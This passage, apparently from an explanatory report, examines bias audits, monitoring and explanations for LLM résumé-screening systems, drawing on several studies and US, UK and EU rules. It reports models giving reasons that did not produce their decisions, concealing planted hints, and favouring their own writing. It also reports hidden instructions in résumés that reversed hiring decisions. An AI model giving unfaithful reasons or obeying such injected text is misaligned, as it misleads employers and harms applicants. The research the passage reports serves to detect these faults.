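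Castleman and colleagues also found a preference for groups that employers have historically disadvantaged. Among equally qualified candidates whose résumés stated their group, the nine models wrongly preferred White men at a rate of 0.14, compared with an average of 0.24 for White women, Black men and Black women. The gap varied by model and job. When the researchers forced the models to choose, GPT-5 showed negligible differences, and for a sales job that required German the gaps shrank or reversed. When one candidate was better qualified, the models wrongly favoured each group at similar rates. The preference therefore seems to matter most in close cases, which are common near a cutoff.

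Part of this result may come from the signals themselves. One template in the study was an award from a national association of professionals of a given demographic group. Awards for Black or female professionals are common, but one for White men would be unusual, and a model might react to that rather than to the candidate's race.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested for discrimination using names alone and found almost none. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, and the models shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often. Both differences are too small to matter much to an employer.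 A candidate's place in the list had at least as large an effect as race. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a position. Roy and colleagues instead found an advantage for candidates listed last, so an employer can't correct for position without testing its own model.

Mistakes in a test's design can also make a system appear to discriminate. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White names. But the two groups of names had appeared on different applications, and comparing them on the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01.

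The study by Roy and colleagues tests for discrimination by caste and tribe, which American audits ignore. The researchers put 80 names on each résumé and compared results for surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with results for other surnames. The surname category had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting, but some gaps between individual names were large. For an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé that lacked some of the qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor", a protected-group surname, 30 points and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. For a senior legal post, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave "Sneha Yadav", whose surname the researchers associate with a reserved category, 78 points and "Sneha Jha" 55.

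These examples do not prove that the surname caused the difference, because the researchers picked them after seeing the results, and with so many comparisons some large gaps will appear by chance. The system's errors cancel out on average, but that does not help a rejected applicant, and a 40-point gap for the same evidence is a serious fault whatever caused it.

Roy and colleagues ran a parallel test on four models, using 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States. They found 29 significant differences between groups, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. With a cutoff of 80, the typical applicant with a Hispanic man's name would fail, while the typical applicant with a South Asian woman's name would pass.

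They also asked the four models to invent names for people in various occupations. Almost none of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women, while over 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists were. Yet the same models showed little average bias when scoring résumés against a job description. A model's stereotypes are therefore poor predictors of its hiring decisions, so an employer should test the model on the task it will do.

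The studies used different models, signals, instructions and forms of judgment, so their disagreement is unsurprising. The large preferences for white names come mostly from older systems, while the evidence on recent models suggests small average effects or preferences in the other direction. However, these findings are weak evidence about any particular product. An employer could be wrong to assume either that its system favours white men or that newer models have solved the problem. Preferring a Black woman over an equally qualified white man because of race or sex is also discrimination, so the test should look for gaps in both directions.

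### When models prefer their own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang found that many LLMs prefer résumés they wrote themselves to equally good ones written by people. This can disadvantage a group even if the model ignores every sign of race, sex and age, because members of that group may use the employer's model less than other applicants do.

Suppose the system selects 5% of applicants who wrote their own résumés and 7% of equally qualified applicants who used its underlying model. That is a 40% advantage, within the range Xu and colleagues measured. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B used the model, the selection rates would be 6.2% and 5.8%, and the impact ratio would be 0.94. That is above the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.8, and a name test would not detect a problem either. The main unfairness is between applicants who used the model and those who did not, whatever their group.

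Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini did not necessarily judge pairs of résumés more accurately when they had written the résumés themselves. But both résumés in each pair came from the same model, so the comparison could not show whether a model prefers its own writing to someone else's. To test that, an employer can have several models, including the one in its hiring system, rewrite résumés that people wrote. Once someone has checked that the facts are unchanged, the employer can compare the system's results for each rewritten version with those for the original.

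### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of whether compulsory audits work. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The audit must be independent and report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover disability or age. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

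New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that believes its recruiters weigh the score alongside other evidence can conclude that the law doesn't apply. The British regulator's findings suggest that many employers would be mistaken about this.

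Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, but not all such software is a covered tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the same law, points out that a missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. The city therefore can't tell from the published audits how many employers are breaking the law.

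The published audits were often uninformative. In the sample collected by Gerchick and colleagues, 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the number of such applicants was known, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants had belonged to the group in question. If they had resembled the applicants who did answer, the share would have been 28%. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats people.

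The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so few cases could have reached it. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DLA Piper.

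Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has expanded DCWP's budget, staff and technical capacity, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, is interested in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees.

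New York's experience is good evidence that an audit requirement achieves little when employers decide whether it applies to them and the city rarely checks. It is weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general, because the city has not tried a requirement with a clear scope, a duty to respond to bad results and active enforcement.

### Why a pooled audit may say little about one employer

The pooled data that Local Law 144 allows can hide a bad result at one employer. Suppose the employer in the running example, with its impact ratio of 0.58, joins an audit with other employers that have a combined 18,000 applicants and select 5% of each group. If the others have the same mix of groups, the pooled data show 612 of 12,000 applicants selected from group A and 388 of 8,000 from group B. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the employer can publish it without revealing that its own ratio is far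 below 0.8.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose 10% of applicants from each group advance for one job and 2% for another. If 800 members of group A apply for the first job and 200 for the second, 84 of the 1,000 advance. If group B applies in the opposite proportions, only 36 of its 1,000 members advance. The pooled ratio of selection rates is 0.43, although the two groups have equal rates within each job. Auditors should compare the groups within each job before combining the results.

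The choice of cutoff matters just as much. For tools that give scores, Local Law 144 audits report the share of each group above the median score, but an employer that interviews 5% of applicants uses a much higher cutoff. In the running example, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a ratio of 0.58 at the real cutoff corresponds to about 0.81 at the median. The system would satisfy the guideline in the audit but fall well short of it in practice. An employer should calculate the ratio at the cutoff it uses and at any others it is considering.

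### Testing as evidence in California

California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules, in force since October 2025, that apply existing employment discrimination law to automated hiring systems. These rules, which are separate from the state's privacy rules, do not require an audit. But if an applicant brings a discrimination claim, evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to the claim and to the employer's defence. The quality, scope and date of the tests matter, as do the results and what the employer did about them.

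An employer that relied only on a pooled audit would therefore have a weaker defence than one that had tested its own criteria and cutoff on its own applicants. Testing does not guarantee protection, and an old test may be of little help if the vendor has since replaced the model. Other states also prohibit discrimination by hiring software but do not prescribe a test. In a review of state and local rules, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it.

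Using tests as evidence could discourage employers from testing, because a bad result may help the applicant's case. For example, if an employer finds an impact ratio of 0.58 and keeps the same cutoff without investigating, an applicant could use that record against it in court. California's rules reduce the incentive to avoid testing by making the absence of testing relevant too, so an employer can't protect itself simply by not testing.

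## What should be checked once the system is in use?

A test before launch shows how one version of a screening system treated one set of résumés. The result can go out of date for four reasons, some of which are easier for an employer to detect than others.

| Change | Effect | Can the employer detect it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates or replaces the model | Scores shift, or depend on different evidence | Usually, by rerunning stored test files, but the cause may stay unknown |
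| The employer edits the instructions, criteria or cutoff | Different people go forward | Yes, unless recruiters write their own prompts |
| Different people start applying | The test files no longer resemble real applications | Mostly, from applicants' qualifications and job histories |
| Applicants write with AI | Scores may rise although the applicants are no better | Only partly, because a résumé doesn't reliably show who wrote it |

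The act passed by the Colorado General Assembly requires vendors to notify employers of material updates "within a reasonable time", which may be after the update takes effect. An update is material if the vendor knows, or should know, that it is likely to materially affect the system's outputs, performance or intended use. Changes to default settings can be material, but routine maintenance and minor bug fixes are not.

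A vendor may not realise how much a small change matters to a particular employer. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, and 100 of the 2,000 applicants in the running example score above the cutoff of 70. If a new version scores everyone four points lower, the ranking stays the same, but only about 48 applicants pass.

The vendor may also depend on another company's LLM. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules required a company that builds its product on someone else's LLM to obtain that developer's documentation where possible and pass it on. But the act's disclosure duties cover only systems that a developer markets, configures or licenses for consequential decisions such as hiring. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a general chatbot may therefore receive no notice when the model changes. An employer that buys a product can ask for a contract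 that includes advance notice of changes and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

Many LLMs rate their own writing more highly than other writing, so a vendor that switches to another company's model may also change which applicants benefit from writing with AI.

### A monitoring routine

The employer should keep its test files and rerun them after every change, and once a month even if no change has been announced. Suppose the old version rejected 3 of the 60 qualified applicants in the test set, and the new version rejects the same 3 and 6 more. If both versions were equally strict, all six changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If each version had been tested on different people, totals as far apart as 3 and 9 would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so reusing the same files makes a fault easier to detect. The vendor should not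 see the files, because it could adjust the product to do well on them.

For each vacancy, the employer should also record the share of applicants above the cutoff, the average and spread of the scores, and each group's selection rate. Comparing these figures with the test results helps show what has changed. If real applicants' scores rise while the test files score the same as before, the applicants have probably changed, but if both rise, the system has probably changed. If scores rise but a smaller share of those who go forward pass the interview, the résumés may have improved more than the applicants' abilities.

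The employer should run the test files more than once in each check. Suppose that before an update, 4 of the 60 qualified applicants passed in some runs and failed in others, and that after the update, 12 do. The result now depends on chance for more applicants, even if the average score is the same.

Complaints and successful challenges can reveal faults that the test files don't cover. If an applicant shows that the system misread a foreign degree, the employer can search for everyone else with that degree and rerun their applications. The number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate, though, because most applicants never learn why they failed.

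The employer should decide in advance which results will lead it to pause the system, since a manager with a vacancy to fill may be tempted to explain away a bad result. These are example rules for a test set with 60 qualified applicants.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The new version rejects one to five more qualified applicants | Someone reads those files before the version goes live |
| The new version rejects six or more additional qualified applicants | The employer stays on the old version, or returns to it |
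| The gap between two groups' selection rates exceeds 2 standard errors | Someone looks for the cause at each stage |
| The gap exceeds 3.3 standard errors | The employer stops automatic rejections until it has found the cause |
| A successful challenge reveals a fault that may affect others | The employer holds the rejection emails and reruns the affected files |

An employer can return to an earlier version only if the vendor still offers it. This does not help people the faulty version has already rejected, so the employer also has to find them and reopen their applications while the job is still available. While the system is paused, recruiters have to read the applications or applicants have to wait. Once the EU AI Act's duties for hiring systems apply, Article 26 will require employers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it endangers health, safety or fundamental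 rights. They must also inform the vendor and the authorities.

### False alarms and slow detection

An employer that checks often will sometimes find a gap that is due to chance. Suppose it compares two groups every month and investigates any gap of more than about 2 standard errors, which chance alone produces 5% of the time. Over 12 months, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With five independent comparisons a month, it is 95%. If the employer instead makes one comparison a month using a running total of applicants, the probability over 12 months is about 20%, still four times the intended 5%.

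The employer can divide the 5% among all 60 checks in the year, which raises the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. False alarms then become rare, but real problems take longer to find. The next table shows how long the employer must collect data before the expected gap reaches each threshold, assuming 200 applicants a month and selection rates of 6% for group A and 3.5% for group B. When the expected gap just reaches the threshold, the chance of detecting the problem is only about half.

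| Group B applicants per month | Months to reach 2 standard errors | Months to reach 3.3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 17 |
| 20 | 19 | 52 |
| 8 | 46 | 126 |

A reasonable compromise is to start an investigation at the lower threshold and stop rejections at the higher one. Neither threshold is much use for a group with eight applicants a month. The employer would learn more by testing the system with paired résumés, since it can produce as many as it needs.

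### How often employers check for bias

The UK regulator, the ICO, expects regular checks but does not require them every month. Its news release *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) calls for regular testing for biased outputs and includes "considering monthly bias reviews" as good practice. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a chapter of the ICO's recruitment report, lists monthly reviews among the good practices that employers described. An employer with ten applicants a month would learn little from comparing selection rates each month, but it could still rerun its test files.

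It is unclear how many employers monitor their systems. The chapter lists ongoing monitoring among the good practices of "many employers," while the ICO's key findings mention only a few that regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

In one case from the chapter, an employer used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates red, amber or green. The ICO found no evidence that the employer periodically checked the tool's decisions for accuracy, fairness or bias, or that it tracked how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates rated red. The ICO concluded that the processing was probably unfair. It did not examine outcomes, so it is unclear whether monitoring would have revealed a fault in the tool.

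Pymetrics is a clearer example of a missed problem. It had the data to find the racial disparities in particular jobs that Bommasani and colleagues later reported, but its own analysis combined the data across jobs.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites press reports of two older cases. An Amazon résumé tool penalised the term "women", as in "captain of women's crew team". An audit of another tool found that the two factors it favoured most were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Neither case shows how well routine monitoring works for an LLM. Employers seldom have to publish the faults they find, so nobody can tell from public cases how often monitoring succeeds.

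### Why wrongful rejections stay invisible

An employer can see how well its hires perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome that a prediction is supposed to match. If the employer hires 20 of the 100 people who go forward and 17 of those hires do well, the system could still be either good or very bad.

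| | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Hires who do well | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Capable people among the 100 who went forward | 60 | 60 |
| Capable people among the 1,900 rejected | 15 | 240 |
| Share of all capable applicants whom the system rejected | 20% | 80% |

The employer sees only the first row. With more years of the same data, it could estimate the success rate of its hires more precisely, but it still could not tell how many capable people it had rejected.

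Hiring only high scorers can also hide how well the scores predict performance. If all 20 people an employer hires scored between 85 and 95, their scores may show little relationship with their performance, even if applicants who scored 40 would have done much worse.

Using these outcomes to improve the system can reinforce its mistakes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses models that both change people's behaviour and determine whose outcomes are observed. In one example, the model accepts only people with a certain characteristic, and all of them turn out well. The data then contain no one without the characteristic, so retraining on this data cannot correct the rule. A screening system that rejects everyone with a gap in employment creates the same problem, because its successful hires appear to support the rule.

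Some methods fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, which is called reject inference in lending. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses a version of it, but points out that neither a model's average error nor certain differences between groups can be determined without further assumptions. Two common assumptions are that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded characteristics would have had similar outcomes, and that everyone had some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under such assumptions, but only a range of possible values when the decision-maker may have used unrecorded information.

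A strict cutoff breaks the second assumption, because an applicant with 69 points has no chance of going forward when the cutoff is 70. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes a similar point about human experts. People whom every expert would reject never appear in the outcome data, so a model has to extrapolate from other people's outcomes.

### Learning about rejected applicants

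The most direct remedy is to interview a few rejected applicants at random. Suppose 2% of the 1,900 rejected applicants would pass the interview. If the employer interviews 40, there is a 45% chance that none will pass. Over ten similar vacancies it would interview 400, and about 8 would pass. The 95% interval for the true rate would then run from 0.9% to 3.9%. At 45 minutes each, the 400 interviews would take 300 hours.

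The employer can sample close cases more heavily if it records each applicant's chance of being sampled. For example, it could interview 20 of the 200 applicants just below the cutoff and 20 of the 1,700 who scored lower. Each person in the first sample represents 10 applicants, and each in the second represents 85. If 3 people in the first sample and 1 in the second pass the interview, the estimate is 3 × 10 + 1 × 85, or 115 applicants who would have passed. One more pass in the second sample would raise the estimate to 200, so the employer needs data from several vacancies before relying on the total. The employer also has to hire some of these applicants to learn about job performance, because interviews don't measure it directly.

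Independent rescoring, in which someone reads a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores, is much cheaper. Doctors face a similar problem when treatment decisions prevent them from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' guesses, and keeps the results separate from those for patients with known outcomes. An employer should likewise keep results for rejected and hired applicants separate, because a recruiter's opinion of a rejected applicant is weaker evidence than a hired applicant's year of work.

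Following applicants' later careers costs little but can mislead. If many rejected applicants soon get the same job at comparable companies, the employer has reason to check its criteria. However, a job title doesn't show how well someone works, and people with public career profiles may differ from those without them. Other employers may also have rejected the same capable people, particularly if they use the same product. An employer needs a lawful basis to collect this information. A voluntary survey would be less intrusive than searching for people online.

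Rescoring seems the best of these remedies for routine use. Random advancement gives better evidence and is worth the cost for employers that fill the same job many times a year.

### Hiring with deliberate exploration

Li and colleagues studied whether a company could find better people by choosing to interview applicants it knew little about. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company from 2016 to 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and 90% of its interviews still did not lead to a hire.

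The researchers built two algorithms that estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The first, a conventional model, selected the people with the highest estimates. The second, an exploring model, selected the people with the highest optimistic estimates, which favoured applicants unlike those in the past data. For example, if one applicant's chance is 12%, give or take 2 percentage points, and another's is 10%, give or take 6, the conventional model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model ranks the second higher, because the optimistic estimates are 14% and 16%. Both models then learned from the outcomes of the people they selected, where those outcomes existed.

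| Who selected the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's estimated share of hires was 5 percentage points lower than the conventional model's, but both did far better than the recruiters. Even without data on applicants' race, ethnicity or gender, the exploring model selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

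The algorithms never ran in live hiring, so the researchers also faced the selective labels problem. They estimated the missing outcomes of applicants the company hadn't interviewed from those of similar applicants it had. This method is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the recorded data. The company also assigned applicants randomly to strict or lenient recruiters, and those who got past strict recruiters did no better later than those who got past lenient ones. This suggests that recruiters weren't spotting good applicants in ways the data missed.

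A more serious limitation is that the study defines a good applicant as someone the company would hire, so any prejudice in the company's later interviews affects the results. The study had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of hires. For them, the algorithms' scores seemed to match later performance better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

The study is good evidence that a company can overlook promising people by relying on its past hires, but it tested models trained on hiring outcomes, not LLMs. An LLM screening system doesn't normally learn from an employer's hiring outcomes, so exploration would help only if someone used the results to change the criteria, instructions or cutoff.

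Employers can reduce the cost by starting with short phone interviews. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) presents algorithms that decide which applicants get cheap early assessments and which get more expensive ones. In simulations with data from a large American computer science graduate programme, these algorithms chose better applicants than the existing process or cost less.

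### Is random advancement fair to other applicants?

If the number of interviews is fixed, each one given to a randomly chosen applicant is taken from a higher-ranked applicant. Suppose an employer with 100 interview places gives 5 to randomly chosen rejected applicants, and the people ranked 96th to 100th lose theirs. If 40% of the displaced applicants would have passed the interview, compared with 2% of the rejected applicants, the employer loses two suitable candidates and gains 0.1 on average. The displaced applicants lose their interviews mainly for the benefit of future applicants.

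The person ranked 96th may have only a weak claim to an interview place, because another run of the model might have ranked them 110th. That justifies a lottery among people near the cutoff, but not giving their place to someone ranked 1,700th. It therefore seems fairer to add interview places than to take them from other applicants, so that the employer pays for information about its own system.

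Random advancement can also waste the time of people with no realistic chance of being hired. The employer should exclude anyone who can't legally do the job, tell applicants that it advances some people at random, and let them decline. Interviewers shouldn't know who came from the random sample, or they may not judge those candidates fairly.

### What should the decision record contain?

To investigate a fault, the employer needs a decision record for each applicant, including those it rejected without human review.

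| What to store | What it lets the employer check |
|---|---|
| The original application and the extracted text | Whether the software lost or scrambled anything |
| The instructions, criteria and cutoff at the time | Whether someone had changed the rules |
| The model version and settings | Which other applicants went through the same version |
| Every score and written output, including repeated runs | Whether the result was stable |
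| Who reviewed the case, what they opened, for how long, and what they decided | Whether the human review was meaningful |
| The reasons, the rejection message and any later challenge | Whether the employer's account stayed consistent |

The employer has to store the system's output as well as its version number, because the vendor may withdraw that version, and even the same version can give a different answer on a second run. The record should identify both the product version and the underlying LLM, because the LLM may change while the product version number stays the same.

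For at least three years after each decision, employers in Colorado must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, these may include version identifiers, change logs and documentation of steps taken to reduce risks, but the act does not expressly require employers to store every score. Vendors must keep their version identifiers, change logs and update notices for at least three years after creating them.

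Colorado's final rules give employers another reason to record what reviewers do. The state's attorney general adopted them on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter. The rules still presume that a score influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or during the process. To rebut this presumption, Staney writes, the employer needs evidence of what else the reviewer considered, how much time they had, and whether they had authority to disagree.

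The law firm Seyfarth warned that under the August draft, employers might have to explain individual decisions and trace the data behind them, using information that their vendors don't currently supply. Before buying a product, employers should therefore check that it can export complete records.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. From 2 December 2027, employers that use covered hiring systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for hiring, because a fault may become noticeable only after the system has been used for several vacancies. The logs also need not include the reviewer's reasons.

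Keeping every record indefinitely would put applicants' privacy at risk, because the records contain thousands of people's work histories and sometimes information about their health. European and British data protection law requires employers to delete personal data they no longer need. An employer can set a deletion date for each record, restrict access until then, and suspend deletion if the applicant brings a claim. It can keep the monthly totals and test results for longer if they don't identify anyone.

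## Can anyone explain why an applicant was rejected?

An employer can usually find out which rules its screening system applied to an applicant and what the system recorded, but nobody can say for certain why a language model gave that applicant a particular score. Someone who asks why an applicant was rejected may be asking any of four questions, and each needs a different method to answer.

| Applicant's question | Can the employer answer it for an LLM? | Method |
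|---|---|---|
| Which rule did you apply? | Fully for a cutoff or a yes-or-no requirement, partly for instructions that the model interprets | Read the stored criteria, instructions and cutoff |
| What did the system record about me? | Yes, if the employer kept it | Look up the decision record |
| What produced the output? | Partly, and better for many applicants than for one | Change one detail in many applications and compare the results |
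| What would have changed it? | Approximately | Rerun the application several times with one fact changed |

Suppose the vacancy with 2,000 applicants is for a backend engineer with three years' experience and skills in REST APIs, SQL and automated testing. One applicant scores 66 against a cutoff of 70, and the model writes that she has no experience of automated testing. The employer can tell her that it rejects everyone below 70 and give her the score and the text the software extracted from her résumé. That answers the first two questions, but she still doesn't know why she scored 66 rather than 72. The easiest reply is to forward the model's sentence about automated testing, but the reason it gives may have had little to do with the score.

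### Why the model's own reasons are weak evidence

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. In the paper's example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. If her age or sex raised her chances and the model mentions only her problem-solving skills, the explanation is incomplete. If those skills made no difference, it is also unsound.

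When a model gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons can't have produced the verdict. They are more text that fits what the model has already written. Many newer models, called reasoning models, reason in writing before they answer. The answer can then depend on that reasoning, but the model can also use information it never mentions.

Castleman and colleagues read the justifications models gave for choosing between equally qualified candidates and found that some were untrue. Models sometimes acknowledged that two candidates were equal, then picked one for a reason such as "better formatting" although the résumés had similar formatting. The researchers suspect that training models to give decisive answers encourages this. The finding shows that a model can invent a reason for an arbitrary choice, but they don't report how often this happened.

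In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, for example by arranging earlier answers in a pattern, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted Claude models' written reasoning and found that the answers depended on it more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two early reasoning models with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

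*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated that test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Young compared each model's answers with and without a hint and, where the hint had changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, they acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. These rates depend partly on how the reasoning is classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

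A simpler keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Many hiring products show recruiters only the final answer, so an employer that wants to know what influenced a score should ask the vendor whether it also stores the reasoning.

Reviews of this research conclude that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but still unreliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls them "far from perfect". *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but also that models often keep reasoning after settling on an answer. A model can probably score a résumé without working through many steps, so the evidence of faithfulness is less reassuring for hiring than for difficult mathematics.

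The most relevant evidence comes from a hiring experiment. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions and asked whether to interview each candidate. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a first name or a pronoun. In several models, signs of race or gender shifted the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points, always in favour of women or Black candidates. The models cited the detail as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where it had changed the decision. One model also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points and usually didn't say so. The effects are small, and across the study's three tasks about a third had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

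In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and someone who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Reasons can still be useful

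Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with planted hints make models' explanations look worse than they are. They asked instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. A second model saw 18 models' answers to questions such as whether an employee was likely to leave, then predicted their answers for a slightly different employee, with and without the explanation. If A₀ is the accuracy without it and A₁ the accuracy with it, the gain is:

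G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, G is 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the mistakes. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

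However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models that made predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2's explanation for letting a car continue straight ahead was that it should not actively intervene, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. An employer can therefore learn something about its system by reading a thousand explanations, but can't tell whether a particular applicant's explanation is misleading.

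Another way to test a stated reason is to supply the information the model said was missing. Rastogi (2026) did this with short encyclopedia profiles in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* In one example, a model ruled out a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

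The results were mixed. Adding the missing fact to a profile clearly had more effect than adding an irrelevant sentence in only one of three versions of the experiment. In another version, the same irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in one it hadn't mentioned, so editing a profile can change the outcome whatever the new sentence says. In a preliminary test, about 32% of specific complaints were plainly wrong because the profile contained the fact. The experiments used small open models to choose films and people, so the figures can't be applied to hiring, but an employer can run the same test on résumés.

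### A reason can fit the résumé without being the real one

Roy and colleagues checked whether four models' decisions, assessments and reasons agreed with one another and with the résumé. They compared each ordinary assessment with one made under improper influence, either from a user without authority or from an instruction hidden in the résumé. In 2,191 comparisons, the ordinary decision was the opposite of the one improperly requested. The request reversed the decision in 93 of these comparisons, and a new fault appeared in the justification every time. A new fault appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 comparisons in which the decision stayed the same.

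This is a good reason to compare assessments with résumés. In this experiment, a careful check could in principle have exposed every successful manipulation. But the researchers counted only new faults, so the 0.4% doesn't measure how often ordinary assessments contain mistakes. They also tested a fixed set of requests, and someone who knew about the check could try to get a favourable decision with a consistent justification.

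Roy and colleagues point out that a reason can also be consistent with the résumé without being faithful to how the model made its decision. Suppose a model takes points off for gaps in employment. It rejects someone who has a two-year gap and no experience of Docker, and writes that the applicant lacks Docker. A reviewer who checks the résumé will confirm that this is true. Yet the applicant might have scored just as badly with Docker, and well above the cutoff without the gap. The employer can find this out only by changing each fact and running the application again.

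### Three ways to explain one rejection

The backend engineer with 66 points did have experience of automated testing. She wrote in her résumé that she "maintained the pytest suite for the billing service", and pytest is a tool for testing software. She has two years and ten months of backend experience, two months less than the employer requires. The employer has three better options than forwarding the model's sentence.

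**A checklist tied to passages.** The model marks each requirement as present, absent or unclear, and quotes the passage it relied on.

| Requirement | Model's finding | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| REST APIs | Present | "built REST endpoints for order tracking" |
| SQL | Present | "wrote PostgreSQL queries for monthly reports" |
| Automated testing | Absent | None |
| Three years' experience | Unclear | "backend developer, March 2023 to January 2026" |

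A reviewer who knows the work can now find the pytest line and correct the third row. The applicant could do the same if the employer sent her the checklist, and she has the strongest reason to look carefully. But the quotations make it easier to check what the model found than what it missed. The models Roy and colleagues tested often failed to notice when an applicant didn't meet a requirement, so a checklist will also credit some people with qualifications they lack.

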